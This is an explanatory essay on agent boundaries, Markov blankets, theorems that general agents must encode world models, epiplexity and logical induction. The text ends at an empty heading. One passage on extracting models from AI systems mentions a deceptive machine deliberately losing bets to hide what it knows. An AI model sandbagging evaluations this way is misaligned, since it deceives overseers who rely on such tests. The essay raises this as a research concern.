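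Garrabrant proves that an agent with at least one possible environment can't observe anything it controls. For example, if you could decide whether it rains, you couldn't follow the policy "make it rain if it isn't going to, and keep it dry if it is". Under this definition of observation, if you move the weather from the environment into the agent, the agent can no longer observe it, although the four possible worlds stay the same.

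*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes operations that move the boundary between agent and environment. Externalizing transfers some of the agent's choices to the environment, and internalizing transfers some of the environment's choices to the agent. For example, if the agent is a corporation, you can externalize everyone's choices except those of the sales department. The sales department is then the agent, and the rest of the corporation is part of its environment.

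These operations relate lines to one another but don't favour any line. Frames also assume that the agent is free to choose any of its options. In the Game of Life, each starting pattern has only one possible future, so you would have to treat the differences between several starting patterns as choices.

### Markov blankets

Some supporters of the free energy principle think that statistics can locate the boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates internal from external ones. Once you know the state of the blanket, the external states tell you nothing more about the internal states, and vice versa:

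p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket).

*Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018) divides the Markov blanket into sensory states, which internal states can't influence, and active states, which external states can't influence. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket.

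Lewandowski and colleagues note that their boundaries resemble Markov blankets, but the two differ in the Game of Life. The 12 cells around a 2 by 2 block are affected by cells on both sides, so they are neither sensory nor active. They also determine the block's behaviour for only one step, so predicting further ahead requires a thicker boundary. For two steps, you need a ring two cells thick, which contains 32 cells.

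Markov blankets can also separate things that nobody would call an agent and its environment. Suppose rain makes a pavement wet, and a wet pavement makes people slip. If you already know whether the pavement is wet, learning whether it rained doesn't help you predict whether someone will slip. The wetness is therefore a Markov blanket between the rain and the slipping, but it isn't the boundary of an agent. If we added the pavement's temperature to the model, the wetness might no longer be a blanket, because rain might also make the pavement icy.

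In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of Markov blanket. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are tools for analysing a model. "Friston blankets", named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They argue that there is good evidence for Pearl blankets, but that these can settle few philosophical questions, while Friston blankets could settle more, but only with strong theoretical assumptions. They accuse researchers of confusing the two.

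Papers on the free energy principle describe blankets in two ways. *Multiscale integration* (2019) describes a blanket as the "evidential or existential boundary" that sets a thing apart from everything else. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (2020) describes it as a set of variables that "we use to stipulatively individuate a system", which suggests that the modeller chooses the boundary.

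Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction between Markov blankets that are only tools and those that are real boundaries, but think it is too sharp and argue for a continuum. This is plausible for a cell, whose membrane is a physical barrier the cell works to maintain. But then the membrane is at least as much a reason to call the boundary real as the statistics are.

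### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They then argue that each of these properties depends on the choice of reference frame.

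The boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in more than one place. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings. Similarly, in a program that learns with a neural network, the agent could be the entire network or only its last few layers. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that the choice of boundary can change important quantities and which policy is best.

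The counting agent shows why the boundary matters for knowledge. Suppose a clerk keeps the counts on a sheet of paper, and after each toss reads the sheet, adds one to the matching count and writes down the result. If the agent is the clerk and the paper together, its state goes from (1, 1) to (8, 4) over ten tosses, and it learns about the coin. If the agent is only the clerk, who remembers nothing between tosses, its state is the same after ten tosses as before the first, and the counts have grown in its environment. The coin, the clerk and the paper do the same things in both cases.

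The other three conditions lead to similar problems. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be the source of its own movement, while a bird flapping its wings does. Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a formal test for this, but its result depends on which variables someone puts in the causal model. We could also say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Whether an agent adapts depends on what counts as a change. The counting agent always responds in the same way to the same counts and the same toss, so it never adapts by one standard, but its estimate changes after every toss, which counts as adapting by another.

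Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their examples justify. A passenger's speed depends on whether you measure it from the train or the platform, but anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one measurement into the other. Similarly, someone who knows about the clerk's paper can describe the learning from either side of the line and predict the same numbers on the paper. Some choices are also more useful than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea of a stance could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they explain or predict behaviour.

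They call their argument purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a proof of their claim to later work. Garrabrant's operations can already convert between boundaries, but they don't cover goals, because Cartesian frames describe what an agent could do but not what it is trying to achieve.

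## Whether success in an environment forces an agent to model it

Once we distinguish an agent from its environment, we can ask whether the agent must model that environment to succeed in it. A doorstop succeeds with at most a trivial model, but it has only one task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works.

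A world model here is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, such as the chance that a door opens when a robot pushes it. Anyone who has all of these probabilities can simulate the environment.

### What the agent has to be able to do

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

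The agent responds to a goal as well as to what it sees. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to judge which is more likely to work.

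Richens and colleagues don't require the agent to be perfect. They choose a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ between 0 and 1, and require that for every goal up to that depth,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

This regret bound means that if δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

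The theorem concerns agents that meet this bound and never choose at random. Such an agent's policy, the rule that turns goals and histories into actions, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, the estimate is within about 0.16 of the true value at a depth of 21, and within about 0.016 at a depth of 2,001. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

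### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The proof contains a procedure for finding each probability. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time a robot pushes it, and an experimenter wants to find that percentage from the robot's behaviour alone.

1. The experimenter picks a number of pushes, say ten, and a threshold k, starting at 0.
2. They give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left now and then push the door ten times with at most k openings, or turn right now and then push it ten times with more than k openings.
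3. They record which way the robot turns first and ignore everything it does afterwards.
4. They raise k by one and repeat until the robot switches from right to left.
5. They divide the value of k at the switch by ten.

The turns are only a way for the robot to show which alternative it has chosen, and any two actions would do. The robot can't affect how often the door opens. It can always get back to the door for another push, because the goal has no time limit. Its chance of success therefore depends on the first turn:

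| k | Chance of at most k openings (left) | Chance of more than k openings (right) | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Right |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

A perfect robot switches at 3, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. That estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because a perfect robot would switch at 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for the push and one for its result, and the first turn adds another, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

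A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must also switch at 3. If it turned left at k = 2, it would succeed only 62% as often as a perfect robot, and if it turned right at k = 3, only 54% as often. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4. But if the goal involves 1,000 pushes, even this robot has to switch between 294 and 306, so the estimate is off by no more than 0.006. An agent that fails often can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

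The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. Suppose the door jams once in 1,000 pushes and the goals involve 100 pushes. The chance of no jams is about 90%, so a perfect robot always bets on "at most k". It would do the same if the door jammed once in 10,000 pushes, and the experimenter would estimate the probability as zero in both cases.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible results per action. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. With goals up to depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals up to depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. For comparison, five equally likely results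 would each have a probability of 0.2. Increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistakes.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made δ equal to 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, because the agents' average failure rate was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate.

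However, every agent in the experiment had built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover an existing model from the agent's choices alone, but no evidence that an agent designed without a model will acquire one.

### Agents that want only immediate results

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need these estimates. Suppose a robot wants the door open one step from now and can either push or pull. It only has to know which is more likely to work. It would push if the success rates were 30% for pushing and 10% for pulling, or if they were 90% and 80%.

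Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer any limits on the transition probabilities from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind. The same choices would also be perfect in any environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever its transition probabilities are.

Nayebi's results suggest that whether an agent must have a model depends more on the kind of choice it faces than on the length of its goal. In one set-up, the agent chooses between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers betting that the door will open to a 25% lottery, but prefers a 35% lottery to that bet, the experimenter learns that its estimate is between the two, even though opening the door takes only one step. Bets at even odds aren't enough, because Nayebi describes two environments with different probabilities in which the best even-odds bets are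 all the same. The agent has to be precise because the experimenter varies the lottery's odds, just as the prices vary in Wentworth's bets.

### Agents that choose at random or can't see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. For these agents, δ has to be below one half. A robot that tosses a coin for its first turn and then does everything right will succeed half the time whatever k is, so it always does at least half as well as the best possible robot. But we can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

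Below that limit, the experimenter can look for the value of k at which the robot's more likely first turn changes. The guarantee is a little weaker than for a robot that never chooses at random. For a door that opens 30% of the time, 1,000 pushes and a failure rate of 0.2, the estimate is within 0.022 of the truth instead of 0.016.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 sequences of results, and the two alternatives together cover all 1,024, while his goals have only two sequences. For example, the robot can choose between an opening on its first push and a run of failures. With a 30% chance of opening, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have a probability of 0.240, so a perfect robot prefers three failures to the opening, but the opening to four failures. These two choices show that the chance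 of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318, a narrower range than the one from ten pushes, although the goals have a depth of at most 9. For agents that don't choose at random, the method's error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

He also extends the theorem to hidden states. It applies even if every state looks the same to the robot, so that it can never tell whether it is at the door or whether the door has opened. Because there is no time limit, a robot that moves and acts at random will eventually push the door ten times, and it might achieve its goal without ever finding out. But its first turn still has to be a good bet, so its policy has to encode how often the door opens.

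Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive, and says it happens because the goals refer to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the robot observes, the blind robot could perform perfectly without encoding anything about the door. He leaves open which probabilities an experimenter could recover in that case. He also says the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

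Nayebi's bets refer to observations, and he proves that an agent must remember whatever would change its best bet in order to do well on them. Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a sensor reads it once with a 10% chance of error and then goes blank. An agent that remembers the reading can win an even bet on the bit 90% of the time. An agent that has forgotten it wins only 50% of the time. Its failure rate is about 44%, because it wins that much less often than the agent that remembers. Any agent with a much lower failure rate must retain some information about the reading.

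### Creatures with no apparent model

Virgo and colleagues cite the work of Valentino Braitenberg and Randall Beer as examples of success with no apparent model.

The neuroscientist Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles whose sensors connect directly to their wheels. In one, a light sensor on each side drives the wheel on the other side, so a light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster and the vehicle swings towards the light. But nobody can give this vehicle a goal. It makes the same first move whatever the goal, and some goals require a different first move, so its failure rate is 1. The error bound then divides by zero, so the theorem implies nothing about the vehicle.

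Beer used simulated evolution to design small neural networks that control simple creatures. One creature moves from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It must act over many steps, unlike the agent that cares only about the next one. But its task never changes, and nobody can ask it to do the opposite or to bet on how often it will succeed. It also sees the falling objects through only a few sensors, whereas the original theorem requires a full view of the environment's state.

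The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple reactions, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering. He argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model", since a robot that can look at a room doesn't need to store a map of it. Like Braitenberg's vehicles, his robots don't meet the premise, because they had built-in behaviours and couldn't take on arbitrary new goals. Real buildings also change, and no robot can see all of one at once.

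Brooks's slogan and the theorem are partly about different things. The theorem assumes the agent can see the full current state, so its agent never needs a stored map either, but it can't see what its actions will do. One of Brooks's robots could find out how easily a door opens by pushing it, but the experimenter's goals require it to choose before the first push. If it could push the door 100 times before choosing, it could start with no idea how easily the door opens and estimate that from the pushes.

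Richens and colleagues accept that agents without explicit models have learned to perform a wide range of tasks. They reply to Brooks that such an agent must contain an implicit model if it is general enough. "Model-free" would then describe how its designers built it, not what it ends up containing.

### How much a narrow agent contains

Narrow agents can still carry information about their environments. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much for an agent that perfectly maximizes a single reward. Suppose an environment has n states and m actions, and every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The agent's policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If you swap the effects of two actions in some state, you turn an environment where one policy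 is best into an environment where another is. Each policy is therefore equally likely to be the best one, and finding out which it is provides

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiments, the figure is about 46 bits, just enough to write down the policy. A full model would contain 1,900 separate probabilities, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 19 that can vary freely. A perfect narrow agent therefore carries some information about its environment, but far too little to simulate it.

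Agents that do well at a limited set of tasks fall between this agent and a fully general one. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that such an agent's policy encodes a partial model covering the actions relevant to those tasks.

Even a complete predictive model can be smaller if it covers only what the agent actually does. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* gives an example in which a model of the whole environment needs infinitely many states, but a model of what can happen given the agent's behaviour needs only finitely many. The three-state agent described at the beginning shows how this can happen. An agent that kept reading the hidden bit could grow more certain of it without limit. The three-state agent replaces the bit after a few readings, so a model of its interaction with the environment needs no states for higher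 levels of certainty.

### Where the information comes from, and what the agent does with it

The proof by Richens and colleagues doesn't depend on learning, although they conclude that a general agent "must have learned" a model. Suppose an engineer measures how often the door opens and gives the robot a table of first turns: right for thresholds from 0 to 2, and left from 3 upwards. The experimenter will recover a probability of 0.3 from this robot, even though it has learned nothing. The blind robot can't have learned about the door from its own observations either, so if it bets well, the information must have come from its designer or from luck. The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Contain" fits the proof better than "need", because the proof is about what a competent policy encodes, however the agent came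 by it.

Also, the table is a model of the door only while the robot is near the right door. In a building where the door opens on 80% of pushes, the robot would be as wrong as the counting agent after a change of coin, and it would no longer meet the regret bound. The theorem's conclusion about the environment therefore depends on the assumption that the agent succeeds there. This fits better with the view that knowledge is a relation to an environment than with the view that the learning rule is enough.

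An agent needs to encode more to keep succeeding when its environment changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes Richens and Everitt's 2024 proof that an agent with low regret across many such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Transition probabilities alone can't answer every causal question. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a door 30% of the time, and one push fails. Nayebi points out that the probabilities don't determine whether a pull would have worked at that moment.

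The theorem also does not show whether an agent uses the information as a model. A robot that calculates its chances makes the same choices as one that consults the engineer's table, and the procedure cannot distinguish them because it uses only their choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that the procedure may also miss a model in an agent that has one but plans badly.

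A very general agent may be unable to rely on a table in practice. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table covering all of them would soon be impossibly large. An agent of realistic size would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. But this argument assumes a limit on the agent's size, which the theorem does not, and the proof requires competence at only a small set of goals.

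The procedure can also recover an agent's mistaken estimates, if the agent acts almost perfectly according to them. Richens and colleagues hope that people will use methods like this to extract models from capable AI systems they don't understand, which is close to what Flint wanted for his robot vacuum cleaner. However, the method relies on the machine trying to achieve the goals people give it. A machine that deliberately lost some of its bets, as Flint feared a deceptive one might, would give the experimenter a false picture of what it knew.

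## Whether knowledge can grow by computation alone

The robot with the engineer's table got its knowledge from someone who had measured the door. It is harder to say where AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, got its knowledge of chess. Its developers gave it the rules and a learning algorithm, but no human games. It played against itself and adjusted a neural network to predict good moves and likely winners. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, it won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

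Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* where the information in AlphaZero's network came from. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program can run the learning algorithm, but the trained network contains tens of millions of numbers. Classical information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which is implausible.

### Two limits on what processing can add

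Suppose that W is some fact about the world, that the data X depend on W, and that someone calculates Y from X without looking at W again. The data processing inequality then states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

For example, a copy of a fair bit with a 10% chance of error carries about 0.53 bits of information about the original. If you copy that copy with the same chance of error, the second copy is wrong 18% of the time and carries only about 0.32 bits. A more careful process could keep all 0.53 bits, but no process could produce more. Likewise, the counting agent's two counts carry exactly as much information about the coin's bias as the full list of tosses, and the agent can't extract any more by studying the list longer.

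Algorithmic complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces something, has a similar limit. For any string x and any procedure f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. This holds because a program can produce f(x) by containing a description of x, a description of f and a few instructions for applying one to the other. If x is the rules of chess and f is AlphaZero's learning algorithm, with a fixed starting number for its random choices, a short program can reproduce every number in the trained network. The network therefore has a low complexity, even though it takes up many megabytes.

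Both results ignore the amount of calculation required. Algorithmic complexity counts a program's length but not its running time. A short program could play chess perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end and working backwards, so by this measure perfect play is simple, even though nobody could run the program to the end. Mutual information also ignores calculation, which is why it was the same for the merchant who had worked out the total number of bolts and the one who hadn't.

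### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues propose two measures for an observer with a limited amount of time. They begin with a time limit T and consider every program P that can, within that limit, calculate the probability of any possible data set and generate random examples. Anyone who wants to use P to compress the data X has to write down the program, which takes |P| bits, and then the data, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits. The best program, P*, minimizes the expected total,

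|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The two parts of this minimum are the new measures:

- the epiplexity of the data is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program;
- the time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))], the expected number of bits still needed for the data.

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the structure that an observer can find and would benefit from storing. Time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to that observer.

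Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A program that treats heads and tails as equally likely needs 1,000 bits to encode the tosses. A program that stores the number 0.70, which takes about 7 bits, needs only about 881 bits for the tosses on average. Storing the number therefore saves about 112 bits overall, and the 7 bits used to store it are structure. For ten tosses, the number would shorten the encoding by only about 1.2 bits, less than the 7 bits needed to store it.

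A thousand tosses of a fair coin have a time-bounded entropy of about 1,000 bits and almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing useful to store. A strictly alternating sequence has very little of either.

### Noise from a short seed

Theorem 12 in the paper proves that a deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. It concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. "Efficient" here means polynomial-time: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. If a generator G turns a seed of k bits, U_k, into a string of n bits, then

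H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c,

where ε(k) is the tiny advantage that an efficient test might have and c is a constant. If the generator stretches 1,000 bits into a million, the increase is about 999,000 bits, minus the small corrections. Ordinary entropy can't exceed 1,000 bits, because 1,000-bit seeds can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different strings.

An efficient program can compress at most about one in a million of all possible strings by 20 bits, because giving some strings a higher probability means giving others a lower one. If it could compress the generator's strings by that much noticeably more often, it would be an efficient test for recognizing them, and by definition no such test exists.

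The theorem depends on the existence of pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers assume but nobody has proved. It also has little bearing on knowledge, because it shows only that computation can make data look more random. Finzi and colleagues prove that the generator's output has almost no epiplexity, so an efficient observer can learn almost nothing from it. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that data with more structure exist, but the amount of structure guaranteed grows only with the logarithm of the data's length, and the proof doesn't identify any examples. The evidence that computation can create structure worth learning therefore comes mainly from experiments.

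### Three rules for a row of cells

One experiment uses elementary cellular automata, simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is live or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule needs eight bits, one for each pattern, and there are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks of the kind used for language models to look at a row of 64 cells and predict what it would be 48 steps later. They let each row run for 1,000 steps before using it, to get past the unusual behaviour that follows a random start. They then estimated the epiplexity and time-bounded entropy of 100 million tokens of results for each of three rules:

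| Rule | A cell's next state | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Fast, then complete | Low | Low |
| 30 | The opposite of its left neighbour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is live, otherwise the same as its left neighbour | None | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Flipped if at least one neighbour is live, otherwise unchanged | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

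Under rule 15, each cell ends up in the state that started 48 places to its left, so the network only has to learn to copy from a fixed distance. The networks couldn't distinguish rule 30's output from noise. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and the networks kept finding more of this structure as training went on. Yet the three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps.

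Finzi and colleagues can't calculate epiplexity exactly, because that would mean searching every possible program. A rough estimate is the area between the curve of a network's prediction error during training and the error's final level. The area is large if the error keeps falling for a long time, and small if it drops at once or never drops. They admit that this method isn't rigorous, and it usually gives a figure several times larger than the stricter method they used for the three rules. In the stricter method, a "student" network learns from examples generated by a "teacher" network, and the estimate is roughly the number of bits needed to describe those examples to someone who already has a copy of the student.

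The stricter method still covers only one type of network, one training algorithm and a limited selection of sizes and settings. Finzi and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be small in most cases and unlikely to change how data sets rank by measured structure.

However, leaving out other programs matters a great deal in this experiment. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate each result exactly with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, which takes far less work than training a neural network. By the formal definition, all three data sets should therefore have almost no time-bounded entropy and very little epiplexity, even at modest time limits. The experiment measures how much structure these networks find when they must learn from examples without being told the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that a learner can find a lot of structure in a market simulator's output,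 but that much of it can vanish if the learner is given the simulator's code.

A further experiment with rule 54 shows this happening as computing power increases. Some networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others could write out every fourth row in between. With little computing power, the direct predictors did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose as they got more, probably because they were learning how more of the moving patterns behave. Past a certain point, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the short rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly.

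Chess has the same trade-off, except that the exact calculation is too long for anyone to complete. A player who could follow every line of play to the end would not need AlphaZero's knowledge of openings or of how much a bishop is worth. AlphaZero needs that knowledge because it can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

### Is the structure good for anything?

A learner can also acquire a procedure that the source of its data never used. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and plant clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this with four steps of rule 30, which the networks could predict perfectly when they saw the whole starting row. When the researchers hid up to five of its cells, the networks had to infer the missing states from the parts of the result they had already seen.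 As the number of hidden cells rose, the estimated epiplexity increased and the computing power the networks needed grew exponentially.

None of this shows that the extra structure is useful. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Finzi and colleagues wrote out each of a set of human chess games in two ways, once with the moves first and once with the final position first. Both versions contain the same information, but it is much harder for a network to work out the moves from the final position than the final position from the moves. The version with the final position first had a higher estimated epiplexity. After some extra training on new tasks, networks trained on that version were about as good at chess puzzles as networks trained on the other, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues warn that higher epiplexity won't always help, because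 it measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether a particular task requires it.

They describe results like these as information created by computation. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, prefer to say that computation makes existing information accessible. In their view, the data processing inequality sets a limit that no amount of computation can exceed, but a learner with limited resources may be far below it. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) similarly says that deterministic processing adds no information in an absolute sense but can make structure explicit for an observer with limited resources.

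This disagreement is mostly about what "knowledge" means. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) avoids it by using two measures. The first is an agent's mutual information with the hidden structure of its environment, and the second is the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. More computation without new data can't increase the first, but it can increase the second.

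### Knowing the axioms but not the theorems

Probability theory had the same problem long before AlphaZero. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a statement must be at least as probable as anything it follows from. A perfect Bayesian therefore has to be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

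This is the problem of logical omniscience, which the statistician I. J. Good recognized by 1950. The betting argument for Bayesian conditioning makes it worse. Suppose you think it fair to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit isn't a 7 can sell you the bet, and you are certain to lose 10 cents. You can avoid all such losses only if you already know every mathematical fact a bookmaker might know.

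It also shows a gap in the view that the learning rule is enough. The Bayesian agent described earlier changes its probabilities only when it receives an input. If it spent a year calculating digits of π without receiving any input, its official beliefs would not change.

In 1970 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that statements carry two kinds of information, both of which depend on how many possible descriptions of the world a statement rules out. Depth information takes account of every contradiction in those descriptions, while surface information takes account only of contradictions that show up at a limited level of logical complexity. A proof can increase surface information by exposing more contradictions, but it can't increase depth information.

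A sudoku roughly illustrates the difference. The printed digits determine the whole grid, so in the sense of depth information they already contain the solution. But at first many digits seem possible in most of the empty squares, and each step of reasoning rules some out. Like epiplexity, surface information depends on a limit, but Hintikka limits the complexity of the descriptions rather than running time.

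### A market in mathematical claims

Hintikka's measure explains what a proof adds, but a reasoner also needs sensible beliefs about claims that nobody has proved yet. To form them, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market with a share for every sentence in a formal language, such as "the millionth digit of π is a 7". A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Each day a slow theorem-proving program adds to its list of proved sentences, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders choose their trades.

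A trader can be any strategy that a polynomial-time program can produce. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. This is a weaker version of the old betting argument, because the reasoner can still lose some bets to a bookmaker who knows more mathematics.

Suppose the reasoner prices shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents each, long before the theorem-prover reaches those digits. A trader can sell one share for each digit. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader will pay out an average of 10 cents per share, so it will be about $100 ahead after 1,000 digits, and its profits will keep growing. If the price is 5 cents, a trader can make money by buying. To stop both traders from profiting, the reasoner has to learn to set the price at about 10 cents, which corresponds to a probability of about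 10%. It learns this before anyone has calculated the digits in question. When the theorem-prover reaches one of those digits, the price of that digit's share goes to $1 or zero.

Nobody has proved that a tenth of π's digits are 7s, and the argument assumes that no efficient method can predict late digits. If one existed, a trader could profit from it until the reasoner's prices reflected it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses the same reasoning to conclude that a logical inductor must eventually learn any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit.

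The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct relies on the fact that for any trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. Each day the algorithm combines more traders into a single "supertrader" and looks for such prices for it. The method resembles prediction with expert advice, except that the reasoner has to do as well as every efficiently computable trader, not just a fixed list of experts.

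Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It uses its computing power inefficiently, and it can't choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply in the long run and give little idea of how long that is. It also doesn't always become certain of a true generalization as it checks more and more cases.

Still, logical induction is a precise example of beliefs that improve through calculation. The reasoner receives a stream of inputs from a theorem-prover, much as the counting agent does from a coin. But the theorem-prover is a program that the reasoner could run itself, without any contact with the outside world. A logical inductor learns from the results of computation as other agents learn from experience.

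### What more thinking can't settle

A logical inductor can learn by computation alone that about a tenth of π's digits are 7s, but not how a coin landed. The same limit applies to the rules of a game. In chess, a player who has no legal move but isn't in check is stalemated, and the game is a draw. Suppose a tournament organizer tosses a fair coin to decide whether stalemate will count as a win instead. Nothing in AlphaZero's training depends on the result of the toss, so its network has no mutual information with the result. By the data processing inequality, a million more games against itself would not change this.

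If the organizer announces the result, AlphaZero's developers gain one bit, and further computation can make that bit very useful. Many endings with a king and pawn against a lone king are drawn only because of stalemate, so AlphaZero would have to learn to play them differently under the new rule. In 2020, DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess, including one in which stalemate was a win. The same learning algorithm produced different strategies for different rules, but people had to choose each set of rules.

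The limit matters more when nobody is sure of the rules. *Financial Epiplexity* points out that a simulated financial crisis can teach a model how crises develop. But if the simulator doesn't match real markets, the model will only get better at predicting the simulator.

Zenil and colleagues argue that a system can improve itself reliably only if something independent of it can show when it is wrong. An experiment can do this in science, and a program that checks proofs can do it in mathematics. AlphaZero had such a check because its network could not change what counted as checkmate, but a language model trained on its own text may have none.

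### Are the rules part of the agent?

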